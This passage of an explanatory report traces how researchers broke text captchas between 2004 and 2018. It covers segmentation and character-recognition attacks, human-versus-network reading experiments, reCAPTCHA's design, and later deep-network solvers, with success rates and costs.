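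For segmentation, they wrote short programs from standard image-processing steps. A typical one turned the image into pure black and white and kept the connected black patches that were about the size of a character. Where lines crossed the text, as at Ticketmaster, the program first thinned all the dark strokes until the lines vanished, then thickened what remained. EZ-Gimpy needed three routines, for images with a black mesh, a white mesh or no mesh, but its letters were easier to find because they were always black, whatever the background colour.

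The recognition network was a standard one. Simard, Steinkraus and Platt had designed it for handwritten digits, at a time when neural networks were out of fashion, and described it in *Best Practices for Convolutional Neural Networks Applied to Visual Document Analysis* (2003). The first two of its four layers find patterns of increasing complexity, and the last two use those patterns to choose a character.

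The network misread 0.4 percent of the test images in a well-known collection of handwritten digits, the best result its designers knew of. They had enlarged the training set by adding copies of the digits that were bent and stretched at random, much as captcha designers distort letters. Chellapilla and Simard used the same network design for every captcha and changed only the training examples.

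They didn't use a language model, which is information about likely letter sequences, such as a dictionary, because one wasn't available for every test and they wanted to compare all six on the same terms. The last column of the table below shows each success rate divided by the limit of 0.01 percent.

| Test | Images segmented correctly | Characters recognized, once located | Characters per test | Success rate | Multiple of the 0.01% limit |
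|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mailblocks | 88.8% | 95.9% | 7 | 66.2% | 6,620 |
| Register.com | 95.4% | 87.1% | 5 | 47.8% | 4,780 |
| Yahoo version 2 | 58.4% | 95.2% | 5 | 45.7% | 4,570 |
| Yahoo/EZ-Gimpy | 56.2% | 90.3% | 4.8 on average | 34.4% | 3,440 |
| Ticketmaster | 16.6% | 82.3% | 6.23 on average | 4.9% | 490 |
| Google | 10.2% | 89.3% | 6.5 on average | 4.9% | 490 |

For Mailblocks, the solver located the characters in 88.8 percent of the images and then recognized each one 95.9 percent of the time. The chance of recognizing all seven is 0.959⁷, or 74.6 percent, so the chance of solving the whole captcha is 0.888 times that, or 66.2 percent.

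All six success rates come from this formula, not from a count of whole captchas solved. The formula treats errors on different characters as independent. If errors cluster in especially messy images, more images are free of errors and the true rates are somewhat higher. No plausible correction would bring the lowest rate, about one success in 20, close to one in 10,000.

The Microsoft solver's success rate on EZ-Gimpy was 34.4 percent, far below the 92 and 99 percent of the programs that used the test's dictionary. The dictionary probably explains much of the gap, though the programs differed in other ways too. Yahoo's switch to random strings would have stopped a program that relied on a word list. But the new test was easier for the Microsoft solver, which read one character at a time, and its success rate rose to 45.7 percent.

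### Why finding the characters was harder

The recognition rates in the table are all between 82.3 and 95.9 percent, but the segmentation rates range from 10.2 to 95.4 percent and account for most of the difference between the strong tests and the weak ones. The solver would have passed Google's test about 48 percent of the time with perfect segmentation, but only 10.2 percent of the time with perfect recognition and its actual segmentation rate.

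Chellapilla and Simard concluded that most errors came from segmentation. Their figures support this for whole-test failures on four of the six captchas. The exceptions were Mailblocks, where segmentation failed on 11 percent of the images and recognition errors caused failures on another 23 percent, and Register.com, where the figures were 5 and 48 percent. The solver passed these two captchas most often, which supports the broader conclusion that a captcha was strong only if its characters were hard to find.

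In 2005 Chellapilla and colleagues wrote that recognition "appears to be a solved problem". The rate at Ticketmaster was 82.3 percent per character, well above the about 23 percent that would be enough to break a test as long as Ticketmaster's if the program could always find the characters. More training images would probably have raised the rate, since Simard and colleagues considered a large training set the most important ingredient of a good network.

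Chellapilla and Simard gave three reasons why segmentation was harder. A program that doesn't know where the characters are has to try recognition at many positions, which takes computing time. It also has to reject everything that isn't a character. Finally, a network can learn what an "M" looks like from a limited set of examples, but shapes that aren't characters, such as two crossing arcs or half of one letter joined to half of the next, are too varied for any training set to cover.

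The third reason is the number of combinations. If an image contains eight characters and the network finds 20 candidates, there are 125,970 ways to choose eight of them, and only one is right. On an image that the researchers had designed to be hard to segment, their network found between one and four false characters for every real one. They calculated that a random choice would be right between once in 12,870 and once in 10,518,300 attempts. The second figure assumes three false characters for each real one, or 32 candidates. Four would give 40 candidates and about 77 million combinations.

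A good solver would exclude most combinations by using the fact that characters run from left to right and seldom overlap much. The network's confidence in each candidate would help it rank the rest. Chellapilla and Simard outlined a program that would work this way but had no results for it yet. Mori and Malik had faced the same problem with EZ-Gimpy, where a dictionary excluded nearly all the wrong combinations, but a dictionary does not help with random strings of letters and digits.

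Segmentation also still needed a programmer. The network could learn a new captcha from new examples, but Chellapilla and Simard had to adapt the segmentation program to each test, which took most of their development time. They could reuse some of the work, since the program for Yahoo's second version was nearly the same as the one for Ticketmaster, with different settings. But they expected that if images were designed to be hard to segment, even a simple change of font, distortion or arcs would require extensive work from an attacker. A website could therefore make attackers redo their programming by changing such a test, even though recognition now took little work.

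Microsoft had already based the test for its Hotmail service on the assumption that segmentation is much harder than recognition, according to *Using Character Recognition and Segmentation to Tell Computer from Humans* (2003). Daily registrations fell significantly after Hotmail introduced the test, with little effect on customer support, which suggests that the test mostly kept out programs. Hotmail's test was not among the six that Chellapilla and Simard attacked. However, their solver passed the second version of Yahoo's test, which they noted was somewhat similar to Hotmail's, 45.7 percent of the time.

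## 2005: people and a small neural network compared on single characters

The 2004 attacks measured how often a program could name a distorted character, but not whether people would do better on the same images. Chellapilla and colleagues made this comparison in *Computers beat Humans at Single Character Recognition*, which they presented at the Conference on Email and Anti-Spam in 2005. Each image contained one character at a roughly known position, so the network and the people only had to identify the character, with no segmentation needed.

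### The network and the readers

The network was the one used in the 2004 attacks. It had two convolutional layers followed by two fully connected layers. In the version that Simard and colleagues built for handwritten digits, the first layer searches the whole image for five simple patterns, such as edges and places where strokes cross. The second layer combines these into 50 more complex patterns at a coarser resolution. The third layer has 100 units, each connected to everything in the second layer, and the last has one output for each possible answer. That version has only about 130,000 adjustable numbers, nearly all of them in the third layer.

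The images showed capital letters and digits in 30-point Times New Roman. The researchers dropped I, O, Q, 0 and 1, which are easy to confuse, leaving 31 symbols. For each experiment they generated 110,000 characters. They used 90,000 to train the network (about 2,900 per symbol), 10,000 to check it during development and 10,000 to test it.

The human readers were 44 employees of a large software company, aged 21 to 58, with normal or corrected vision. They worked in their own offices at their own pace. The seven experiments had 33 settings in all, each with 100 test characters. Each screen showed ten characters picked at random from one setting, each in a separate box with an answer field below it. Participants took 19 seconds per screen on average, or about two seconds per character. The human average for each setting rests on at most 440 answers.

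### Seven distortions

Two of the experiments bent the characters. The software gave every pixel a random shift, then smoothed the shifts so that neighbouring pixels moved together. Heavy smoothing produces global warp, which bends and stretches the whole character. It was meant to defeat template matching, in which a program compares the image with stored model letters. Lighter smoothing produces local warp, small ripples about as wide as the strokes. This was aimed at programs that look for features such as stroke thickness or serifs, the small feet on Times letters. The level of warp is proportional to the average distance that the ink moves.

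The other five experiments added arcs. Foreground arcs are the same colour as the characters, and designers use them to join neighbouring characters. Background arcs are the colour of the background and cut characters into pieces. Thin arcs were 2 pixels wide and thick ones 4 to 5, to resemble the thin and thick strokes of Times. The researchers tested thin and thick arcs of both colours, as well as thick foreground arcs that could touch a character but not cross it.

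They set the number of arcs with a density *D*. An image of width *W* and height *H* with font size *S* had *WHD*/*S*² arcs, rounded up. Their images were 90 by 50 pixels, and densities from 0.5 to 2.5 gave between 3 and 13 arcs.

The researchers also shifted every character, scaled it by up to 20 percent and rotated it by up to 20 degrees. The arc experiments included a little warp of both kinds. The strongest settings went far beyond what a website could use, because the researchers wanted to see where people and the network failed.

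### Who read better

| Distortion | People | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Local warp, levels 20 to 80 | Very accurate up to 40, poor from 60 | Above 99.5% up to 60, above 96% at 80 |
| Global warp, levels 120 to 300 | Accurate below 200, then a gradual decline, but always above 85% | The same pattern, marginally better |
| Thin crossing arcs | Accurate up to density 1.5, then a quick decline | Above 95% throughout |
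| Thick crossing arcs | Accurate at density 0.5, then a steep decline | Also a steep decline, but clearly better than people |
| Thick arcs that don't cross | Close to 100% | Close to 100% |
| Thin background arcs | Close to 100% | Close to 100% |
| Thick background arcs | Few errors below density 1.5, a mild decline above it | Almost no change |

The network was clearly more accurate than people under strong local warp and under dense crossing arcs, whether thin or thick. In the other conditions, the two were level or the network was slightly ahead. Some of these small leads may be due to chance. If people get 98 percent of 440 characters right, the margin of error is about 1.3 percentage points either way, so it is more accurate to say that the network matched people in the easy conditions than that it beat them.

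Thick crossing arcs were the only distortion that seriously hurt the network. *A Security Analysis of Automated Chinese Turing Tests* (Algwil, Cireşan and colleagues, 2016) reports that at the highest density of arcs, the network's accuracy was still above 60 percent, while people's had fallen below 10 percent. A program that names 60 percent of characters correctly would solve an eight-character test 1.7 percent of the time if it knew where the characters were and its errors were independent. That is 168 times the limit of one success in 10,000 attempts. A person with 10 percent accuracy would pass once in 100 million attempts.

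In all 33 settings, even those that made the characters unreadable to people, the network's accuracy stayed above the roughly 32 percent at which an eight-character test would keep machines out. Chellapilla and colleagues concluded that designers could no longer expect the task of recognizing characters to make a captcha much more secure.

### The companion study

Chellapilla and colleagues published the network's exact error rates on similar single characters in *Building Segmentation Based Human-Friendly Human Interaction Proofs (HIPs)*, also from 2005. The last column of the table below converts the error rate at the strongest setting into a success rate on eight-character tests, again assuming known positions and independent errors. "Baseline" means additional mild scaling, rotation and warp.

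| Distortion | Settings | Errors per character (%) | Eight-character tests solved at the strongest setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | up to 45° either way | 0.00 | 100% |
| Global warp | 120 to 360 in steps of 60 | 0.04, 0.29, 2.40, 4.81, 8.08 | 51% |
| Local warp | 20 to 80 in steps of 20 | 0.01, 0.04, 0.54, 3.51 | 75% |
| Local warp + baseline | 20 to 80 in steps of 20 | 0.01, 0.22, 1.19, 5.23 | 65% |
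| Thin crossing arcs + baseline | density 0.5 to 2.5 in steps of 0.5 | 0.04, 0.19, 0.75, 1.62, 3.07 | 78% |
| Thick crossing arcs + baseline | the same | 0.27, 2.08, 6.11, 22.95, 34.04 | 3.6% |
| Thick arcs that don't cross + baseline | the same | 0.16, 0.29, 0.36, 0.22, 0.30 | 98% |
| Thin background arcs + baseline | the same | 0.00, 0.00, 0.01, 0.00, 0.06 | more than 99% |
| Thick background arcs + baseline | the same | 0.01, 0.10, 0.19, 0.47, 1.16 | 91% |

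Errors under thick crossing arcs rose from 6 to 23 percent as the arc density increased from 1.5 to 2.0. Chellapilla and colleagues explained that at these densities the arcs cover significant parts of the character, leaving less to recognize.

The companion study also included three trials in which people, again from a large software company, read strings of eight characters instead of single ones. The researchers measured the share of characters read correctly. Everyone saw the same image at each setting, so one unusually easy or hard image could distort a result.

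In the first trial, 76 people read 68 strings in about 15 minutes. On undistorted text, 73 of them made no mistakes and the other three missed one character each. People read moved or rotated characters with at least 99 percent accuracy, and stretched or squeezed characters with at least 98 percent. They coped with global warp up to level 270, but their accuracy dropped sharply beyond that. They read locally warped text very well up to level 45 and very badly from level 70. With the baseline distortions added, they remained accurate up to level 55 and then got gradually worse.

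The second trial had 29 participants and tested up to 36 foreground arcs per string. Accuracy was 92 percent or above with thick arcs that didn't cross the characters. With thin crossing arcs, it was above 90 percent at every setting except the highest. Thick crossing arcs were again the hardest, and people did reliably worse with 27 or more of them than with 22 or fewer.

The third trial, with 38 participants, tested up to 54 background arcs. With thin arcs, accuracy was always at least 99 percent. With thick arcs, it was at least 95 percent up to 27 arcs, above 80 percent up to 45, and below 25 percent at 54.

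Chellapilla and colleagues warned against comparing these human results directly with the network's at high levels of distortion, because people had to find the characters as well as name them, while the network only had to name them. The researchers still didn't expect people to do much better with the characters already separated, because people are very good at separating characters themselves. The study with 44 participants was a fairer test because it put each character in its own box.

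The box may also have made it harder for people to tell thin crossing arcs from parts of letters. With these arcs, the 44 people reading single characters quickly got worse above density 1.5, while the 29 people reading whole strings stayed above 90 percent at nearly every setting. This may be only because the images and the numbers of arcs differed. But a reader who sees the full string can also follow an arc from one letter to the next and recognize that it belongs to neither, while a small box shows only a short piece of the arc. If this matters, the network's lead under thin arcs comes partly from how the characters were shown to people.

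### Was the comparison fair?

*A comparative biology approach to DNN modeling of vision* summarizes three conditions that the psychologist Chaz Firestone set for comparing people with neural networks. Researchers should give the network human limits, give people the network's limits, and fit the task to each of them. In the 2005 experiment, people and the network were given the same kinds of image and the same question, but very different preparation.

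The network had been trained on 90,000 labelled examples of the distortion it faced, while the participants had no practice. At their pace of about two seconds per character, they would have needed nearly 48 hours to look at that many examples. The network also could not answer with any of the five excluded symbols. Chellapilla and colleagues don't mention telling the participants about the exclusions, so some people may have lost points by typing "O" for a bent "D".

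Later work on photographs shows how much training matters. Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, asked people and networks to sort distorted pictures into 16 categories, such as bird, car and chair. People saw each picture for a fifth of a second. Networks trained on one type of distortion beat them by a large margin on that type. But a network trained on eight types of image got only 11 to 14 percent right on a kind of visual noise it had never seen. Guessing would give about 6 percent, and a network trained on that noise scored above 70 percent. People handled unfamiliar distortions much better than networks did.

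The 2005 result therefore shows that a network can learn a known distortion well enough to match or beat people who haven't practised it, not that the network was better at vision in general. This is still the right comparison for captcha security, because an attacker can collect examples of a website's test, while ordinary users won't train for it.

An attacker may have fewer examples, however. In 2004 Chellapilla and Simard trained on perhaps a tenth as many characters per website and still broke all six tests.

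### Unfamiliar images in 2025 and 2026

A distortion that a program has not learned can still separate people from machines. *Sorry Robot, Happy Human* (İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues, 2026) tested six commercial models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic that accept both images and text. Each of the 300 test images overlaid two phrases letter by letter, with one drawn in thin outlines on top of another formed by soft shading. Ten people read the shaded phrase perfectly in 96.3 percent of the images. No model did so in more than 1 percent, even when told there were two layers.

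When the researchers shrank the images until the outlines disappeared, the models read 93.7 to 100 percent of the shaded phrases. İncidelen and colleagues suggest that the models give priority to sharp outlines when both layers are visible. The researchers did not train a model on these images, so the study does not show how long the gap would last if an attacker did.

*HueManity* (2025), a collection of test images with characters hidden in patterns of dots, suggests that a captcha of this kind might not last long. People read 93.25 percent of the mixed letters and digits correctly, and a standard image-recognition network with extra training on the patterns read 94.5 percent. On images with only digits, people scored 99.37 percent and the network scored 96.5 percent. Both network scores are much higher than an attacker would need.

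### Other readers, fonts and alphabets

The participants' background probably made the test harder for the network to win. They worked with computers every day, and 31 of the 44 reported at least an undergraduate degree. The general public, which includes people with poor eyesight and people who rarely read Latin letters, would presumably score lower on average. The prize helped the network, because it was a games console awarded by raffle, which gave participants no financial reason to look closely at a difficult character.

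The use of a single font is a more serious gap, because it leaves open whether a website could defeat a trained network by changing fonts. Menezes and Kirovski tested this in *A Few Simple Guidelines Related to Image CAPTCHAs* (2011) with about 200 fonts from Windows 7. They used the same type of network as in 2005 and made 50 distorted versions of each capital letter in each font, 30 for training and 20 for testing. A network recognized 81.7 percent of letters in the font it had learned and 77.7 percent in other fonts. They then trained a single network on the most useful font for each letter. Across all the fonts, its accuracy was only about 1 percentage point lower than that of networks tailored to each font, so changing fonts would hardly slow an attacker down.

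Algwil and colleagues extended the 2005 experiments to 3,755 common Chinese characters, which a small network could not read reliably. With two convolutional layers, it recognized 68 percent of the characters in a trial with 1,000 of them, but less than 35 percent in a trial with all 3,755. Deeper networks with four convolutional layers did much better. One misread only 0.34 percent of warped characters. When 16 thin arcs were drawn across each character, the researchers averaged the answers of four large networks and misread about 10 percent. Training for the larger alphabet took more computation, but even the largest network, with more than 650 times as many connections as the small one, needed only about 5 thousandths of a second to read a character on a graphics card that was already old in 2016.

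### A study in which people did better

Menezes and Kirovski also argued that people are not always worse than computers at these tests. They showed five well-separated letters at a time to 144 employees and interns at a software company. Participants had ten minutes to solve as many tests as they could, and the one with the best combination of speed and accuracy won a games console. Together, the participants answered 4,230 tests in an average of 4.2 seconds each. Their accuracy was 98.4 percent, well above the network's 81.7 percent.

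The conditions favoured people, however. Menezes and Kirovski knew of the 2005 results and limited the warp to levels at which they expected people to read at least 97 percent of the letters. People saw only three common fonts, while the network's result is an average over about 200 fonts. A network trained on one font had at most 30 examples of each letter, compared with about 2,900 per symbol in 2005. When the researchers trained a single network on all 156,000 training images, they described its accuracy as similar to that in earlier work.

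Their results show that people can beat a network trained on few examples when the distortion is mild. The experiments didn't include heavy distortion, so they don't contradict the network's lead there. The disagreement matters less for security than for deciding who reads better, because a program with 81.7 percent accuracy per letter would solve about 36 percent of five-letter captchas if the letters' positions were known.

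Menezes and Kirovski proposed leaving out letters that programs find easy. Their network seldom confused D, M, N or S with other letters, and choosing a better set of letters reduced its accuracy by about 4 percent. On a five-letter test, that would lower the program's success rate from 36 percent to a little under 30 percent. A website could adopt this without burdening its users, but the success rate would still be nearly 3,000 times the limit of one in 10,000.

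### Why more distortion hurt people more

This is partly because captcha designers bent letters much as Simard and colleagues had bent digits to enlarge their training set. An attacker can likewise generate bent letters with known answers and train a network on them. The network learns which features of a letter survive the bending, so it can use those even if features a programmer might have chosen, such as stroke thickness, disappear.

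A network learns to ignore a transformation once, before the attack. Simard and colleagues pointed out that it then needs no additional computing time to read an image. An attacker who faces stronger warp may have to train a new network, but each attempt takes no more computing time than before. Stronger warp makes every test harder for users, who fail more often.

The local warp experiment, with 44 participants, shows that a website could make its test much harder for people without stopping the network. People still read very accurately at level 40. If the designer raised the warp to 60, people would do poorly, while the network would still name more than 99.5 percent of the characters correctly. If the position of each character were given, the network would solve at least 96 percent of eight-character tests at that level and about 72 percent at level 80.

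People also have much less room for error than attackers do. A distortion that makes people miss one character in 20 cuts their success rate on eight-character tests to about 66 percent, while the same loss of accuracy would hardly matter to an attacker.

Chellapilla and colleagues called the range of difficulty in which people pass and programs fail the "sweet spot", and warned that it might not exist. Their experiments found none for recognition alone. *Designing Human Friendly Human Interaction Proofs (HIPS)* reported that changing certain distortions produced captchas that people found difficult and programs could still break.

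They therefore looked for a level of segmentation difficulty that people could handle and computers could not. The 38 people in the companion study's third trial also read two captchas filled with extra arcs that could pass for pieces of letters. They got more than 91 percent of the characters right on one and more than 89 percent on the other, which the researchers considered very accurate. But if errors were independent, people who read 91 percent of characters correctly would pass only 47 percent of eight-character tests. The real pass rate was probably higher, since errors tend to cluster in the worst images, but it may still have been well short of the 90 percent target for people.

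## 2005 to 2018: separating touching letters, the last difficulty, is solved

After 2005, a text captcha could stop programs only if its characters were hard to locate and separate, because a small neural network could recognise single characters as well as people could. Microsoft had designed the captcha for Hotmail and its other services on this principle. By 2007 it showed eight capital letters and digits, mildly warped, among random arcs. Thick arcs ran close to the characters without crossing them, thin arcs crossed them, and thin arcs in the background colour cut through them. Microsoft left out thick arcs that crossed the characters. These were the only distortion that had seriously reduced the network's accuracy in 2005, but they had reduced people's accuracy even more. The remaining arcs did little to hide a character, so they protected the captcha only if programs mistook them for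 characters.

### Telling arcs from characters

Yan and El Ahmad (2008), in *A Low-cost Attack on a Microsoft CAPTCHA*, told the two apart with simple measurements and no machine learning. They studied 100 of Microsoft's images and wrote a program that works roughly like this:

1. Turn the image black and white, and close any gap one pixel wide, since background arcs usually cause these.
2. Cut the image wherever a column has no dark pixels, then find every separate connected shape in each piece.
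3. Keep any shape with a closed loop, such as an A or an 8, because arcs don't have loops. Among the others, discard shapes of 50 pixels or fewer and shapes that lie above or below the line of characters.
4. If more than eight shapes remain, discard the first or the last. If fewer than eight remain, some of them must be joined characters, and these are usually the widest.
5. Cut each group of joined characters into parts of equal width.

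The program correctly segmented 92 percent of 500 new images, taking about 80 milliseconds per image on an ordinary desktop computer. Yan and El Ahmad assumed, without building the recognition step, that a network would name 95 percent of the separated characters correctly, a cautious figure based on Microsoft's own research. That gives an estimated success rate of 0.92 × 0.95⁸, or 61 percent, compared with Microsoft's target of 0.01 percent. At the 8 cents an hour assumed earlier for running a computer, a pass would cost about 0.0003 cent, plus a little for recognition, compared with 2 cents for a hired typist.

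Chellapilla and Simard had expected segmentation to be hard because a program has to choose among so many combinations of candidate shapes. Yan and El Ahmad's program avoided most of this choice because it could distinguish most arcs from characters by size, shape and position. The captchas also had a fixed length, so the program always had a set number of characters to find.

Other tests that relied on segmentation did no better. A variant of the program segmented 77 percent of the images in the test that Yahoo used until March 2008, which joined characters with slanting lines, and its estimated success rate was about 60 percent. In *The robustness of a new CAPTCHA*, El Ahmad, Yan and Marshall segmented 78 percent of the images from the file storage site Megaupload, in about 120 milliseconds each. In 2011, Yan and El Ahmad's *Captcha Robustness* still described limiting programs to a success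 rate of 0.01 percent as a commonly accepted goal, although the rates against all these tests were thousands of times higher.

### Letters pushed together

Google's test squeezed the letters of a made-up word together until many of them touched, without adding arcs. Yan and El Ahmad's program segmented only 12 of 100 Google images, all by finding letters that were still separate, and they noted that closing the remaining gaps would defeat the program. They judged this crowding the most promising defence then in use. By 2010 Microsoft, Yahoo and eBay also used touching or overlapping characters.

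Yahoo's first version, from March 2008, was still weak. It varied the number of characters, but a program could estimate the number from the width of the text. Yan and El Ahmad segmented 33.4 percent of the images by cutting the text into equal parts or along slanted lines, for an estimated success rate of 25.9 percent.

Crowding also confuses people, because when letters touch, "cl" looks like "d", "rn" like "m" and "vv" like "w". Yan and El Ahmad found such confusing characters in 6 percent of Google's images and about 10 percent of Yahoo's new ones. If people fail on all of these, Yahoo's failure rate is already about 10 percent before counting typing mistakes, and 10 percent was the most that designers were willing to accept.

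Yan and El Ahmad doubted that any single segmentation attack would work on every text captcha, because designers had hundreds of variations to choose from. They expected researchers to build a toolbox of separate attacks. If they were right, a website could still make attackers write new code each time it redesigned its captcha, and text captchas had little other protection left.

### Words from scanned books

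In 2007 the Carnegie Mellon group launched reCAPTCHA, which took its words from old books and newspapers. Two character recognition programs read each scanned page. If they disagreed on a word, or if the word wasn't in an English dictionary, the system marked it as suspicious. In about 96 percent of these cases, at least one program had misread the word.

The system distorted each suspicious word further and showed it next to a control word with a known reading. The user had to type both words, which appeared in random order, but passed or failed only on the control word. If the user typed the control word correctly, the system counted the other answer as a vote on how to read the suspicious word.

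reCAPTCHA counted each person's reading as one vote and each program's as half a vote, and it accepted a reading that had 2.5 votes. Two people who agreed with each other and with one of the programs were therefore enough. If the first three people agreed and both programs had read something else, the word became a control word for later users. This gave reCAPTCHA a steady supply of images, with known answers, that people could read and the two programs could not.

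After a year, people had solved 1.2 billion of these captchas and transcribed more than 440 million words. Von Ahn and colleagues checked 24,080 words from the archive of *The New York Times* and found that the system had transcribed 99.1 percent correctly, compared with 83.5 percent for a standard recognition program. Users took 13.06 seconds on average, about the same as for an ordinary seven-letter captcha. They succeeded 96.1 percent of the time overall, but the rate varied with language, from 92.6 percent in one non-English-speaking country to 97.4 percent in the highest-scoring English-speaking one.

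Von Ahn and colleagues also reported that their own implementation of the 2003 and 2004 attacks failed on reCAPTCHA every time. This is weak evidence that reCAPTCHA was secure, because those attacks had relied on dictionaries of a few hundred words or on segmentation programs written for one website's images, and would probably have failed on any unfamiliar test. reCAPTCHA had more than 100,000 control words, and nobody had yet written a solver for it. *The End is Nigh* (Bursztein, Aigrain and colleagues, 2014) reports that a later solver, written for the 2011 version, passed 40.4 percent of the time.

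A better argument for reCAPTCHA was that breaking it would be useful. Control words made up about 4 percent of the words in the scanned books. A program that could read a proportion *p* of them could correct a further 0.04*p* of all the words, so a solver with a 50 percent success rate would fix 2 percent of the text. This reduction was informative even for solvers that usually failed, unlike the one for Matcha.

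### How often people pass

Bursztein, Bethard and colleagues (2010) measured how well people do on whole tests, the level programs had to beat, in *How Good are Humans at Solving CAPTCHAs?* They collected 13 kinds of image captcha from popular websites and paid workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks, to solve 5,000 of each kind. Three people answered every image. All three agreed on 71 percent of the images, and on about 6 percent they gave three different answers.

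The researchers didn't have the correct answers, so they calculated an "optimistic" success rate. They counted three correct answers when all three people agreed on an image, two when two people agreed, and one when nobody agreed. The true rate can't be higher than this, because two different answers to the same image can't both be right. The optimistic rate averaged 87 percent.

| Test | People's success rate, at most | Seconds per attempt | Seconds per pass |
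|---|---|---|---|
| Authorize.net | 98% | 6.8 | 6.9 |
| eBay | 93% | 7.3 | 7.8 |
| Yahoo | 88% | 10.6 | 12.0 |
| Google | 86% | 9.7 | 11.3 |
| Microsoft | 80% | 13.0 | 16.3 |
| reCAPTCHA | 75% | 11.9 | 15.8 |
| Mail.ru | 70% | 12.8 | 18.3 |

The last column is the time per pass, in seconds. Seven of the 13 tests were below the 90 percent target even on this generous count, including those of Google, Microsoft and Yahoo, which all used touching letters.

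The workers' 75 percent for reCAPTCHA and the 96.1 percent that its designers reported measure different things. The workers had to agree on both words, while the website checked only the control word. If both words are equally hard and errors are independent, a 75 percent success rate on the pair implies about 87 percent on each word. Website users could also ask for a new pair if they couldn't read the first. This option probably also explains why eBay recorded a success rate of 98.5 percent on about 14 million captchas during a week in 2009, 5.5 percentage points above the workers' rate. A fair estimate for people on whole tests is therefore between about 70 and 98 percent, depending on the test and on whether they can skip hard images.

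### One network for the whole string

Google can make its maps more accurate if a program reads the house numbers in its Street View photographs. Earlier programs located the number, split it into digits and recognized the digits in separate steps. *Multi-digit Number Recognition from Street View Imagery using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Goodfellow, Bulatov and colleagues, 2013) describes a single network trained to do all three at once.

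The network turns the whole image into one set of features. Six classifiers, small components that each choose among a few options, then use these features. One gives the probability of each possible length, from no digits to five or "more than five". The other five give the probabilities for the first digit, the second digit and so on. The probability of a particular number with *n* digits is

P(length = *n*) × P(first digit) × … × P(*n*th digit)

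Goodfellow and colleagues illustrated this with a house number, 175, next to the edge of a door that looks a little like a fourth digit. Suppose the network gives a probability of 0.9 to the number having three digits and 0.09 to it having four, and gives 0.9 to each of the digits 1, 7 and 5 in their places and 0.2 to a final 1. The probability of 175 is then 0.9⁴, or about 0.66, and that of 1751 is 0.09 × 0.9³ × 0.2, or about 0.013, so the network outputs 175 without first separating the digits.

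The network learned this from images paired with the right numbers. The best version had eleven hidden layers, meaning layers before the final output, while the 2005 network had three. Versions with fewer layers did worse, and making a shallow network larger didn't make it perform as well as the deep one. Goodfellow and colleagues suggested that the early layers locate and separate the digits, so the later layers only have to recognize them. They didn't test this explanation directly, but the experiments support their claim that depth mattered.

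On a public collection of about 200,000 house numbers, the network read 96.03 percent of complete numbers correctly, still slightly behind human operators, who were right about 98 percent of the time. When it skipped the images it was least confident about, it reached 98 percent accuracy on the remaining 95.64 percent of the collection.

The researchers then trained a similar network on millions of reCAPTCHA images, each showing one of the two words. On 100,000 new images from the hardest category, it read 99.8 percent of the words correctly, failing on one in 500. reCAPTCHA's users in 2008 had failed about once in 26 attempts, though the researchers didn't test people on the same images as the network. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that distorted text alone had become much less useful for telling people from machines, but added that reCAPTCHA by then also relied on other signals.

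### Scoring every possible cut

Bursztein, Aigrain and colleagues, who worked at Google and Stanford University, solved the same problem with much less training data. Their solver doesn't commit to one segmentation. It considers many and keeps the one that produces the most convincing letters:

1. Trace the top and bottom edges of the text, and connect the points where these curves change direction. Each connecting line is a possible cut.
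2. Treat the piece between any two cuts as a possible character if its width is plausible.
3. Compare each piece with labelled examples, and score how closely it resembles the nearest ones.
4. Combine the scores along the possible left-to-right sequences of pieces, and choose the answer with the most support.

During training, when the solver misreads a piece between two it read correctly, a person says whether the cut or the recognition was wrong. A misread character becomes a new training example, while a badly cut piece is useful only as a reject.

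Lines drawn across the text were a problem until the researchers added "line" to the list of characters that the solver could recognize. This raised the success rate on one test used by the Chinese search engine Baidu from 8.78 to 17.27 percent before any human feedback. A few examples were enough for the solver to learn the lines on this test, although Chellapilla and Simard had thought in 2004 that shapes other than characters were too varied for a network to learn.

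The number of possible sequences grows exponentially with the length of the text, and an early version could take nine hours on a twelve-letter captcha. The researchers made it faster by discarding unlikely cuts and by deciding on two letters at a time. The table shows the best results and those of a fast version that reads the text from both ends. The last column is again based on a computer that costs 8 cents an hour.

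| Test | Best success rate | Fast version | Seconds per attempt | Cost per pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu, 2011 | 38.7% | 33.4% | 3.9 | 0.026 cent |
| Baidu, 2013 | 55.2% | 54.4% | 1.9 | 0.008 cent |
| CNN | 51.1% | 51.1% | 4.9 | 0.021 cent |
| eBay | 51.4% | 47.9% | 2.3 | 0.011 cent |
| reCAPTCHA, 2011 | 22.7% | 21.7% | 7.2 | 0.073 cent |
| reCAPTCHA, 2013 | 22.3% | 19.2% | 4.6 | 0.053 cent |
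| Wikipedia | 28.3% | 28.3% | not given | not known |
| Yahoo | 5.3% | 3.7% | 8.0 | 0.48 cent |

The paper's abstract gives 33.34 percent for reCAPTCHA, but this report uses the lower figures from the paper's detailed results. The researchers used the same settings for all eight tests and fewer than 1,000 training images for each. Baidu had switched to hollow letters by 2013, which made its test easier for the solver.

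People still did much better than this solver on whole tests, but every known cost in the table is below the 2 cents assumed for an American typist. A lower-paid typist could compete with it on the harder tests. Bursztein and colleagues defended publishing their method partly by arguing that hiring cheap labour cost less than reproducing it.

They also looked for an amount of overlap that would stop the solver but not people. Mechanical Turk workers read 16,000 six-letter images whose letters overlapped by zero to seven pixels. When the overlap was large enough to bring the solver's success rate close to zero, people's success rate was below 20 percent. In this font, overlap alone provided no usable "sweet spot" of the kind that Chellapilla and colleagues had looked for in 2005.

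Making the strings longer wasn't a good defense either. In another experiment, people needed about 2.6 seconds to start and almost one second more for each character. The solver processed two letters at a time to keep the computation manageable, which lowered its accuracy by less than 5 percentage points. Google's designers were meanwhile trying to make captchas easier for people. *Easy Does It*, by Bursztein, Moscicki and colleagues, describes two new captchas designed for usability after a study with more than 27,000 respondents.

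Yan later helped develop the kind of general attack he had doubted in 2008. *A Simple Generic Attack on Text Captchas* reports success rates from 5 to 77 percent on tests used by Google, Microsoft, Yahoo, Amazon and others. The attack took an average of less than 15 seconds per image on a standard desktop computer.

### Fewer labelled examples

An attacker usually has to pay people to label training images. A label costs about as much as an answer from a hired typist, so a solver that needs a million labels must pass about a million tests before it becomes cheaper than hiring typists. Google could train on millions of reCAPTCHA images because it owned the service. For anyone else, the need for labels was itself a barrier, though a modest one for a large spammer, since a million labels at 0.1 cent each cost $1,000.

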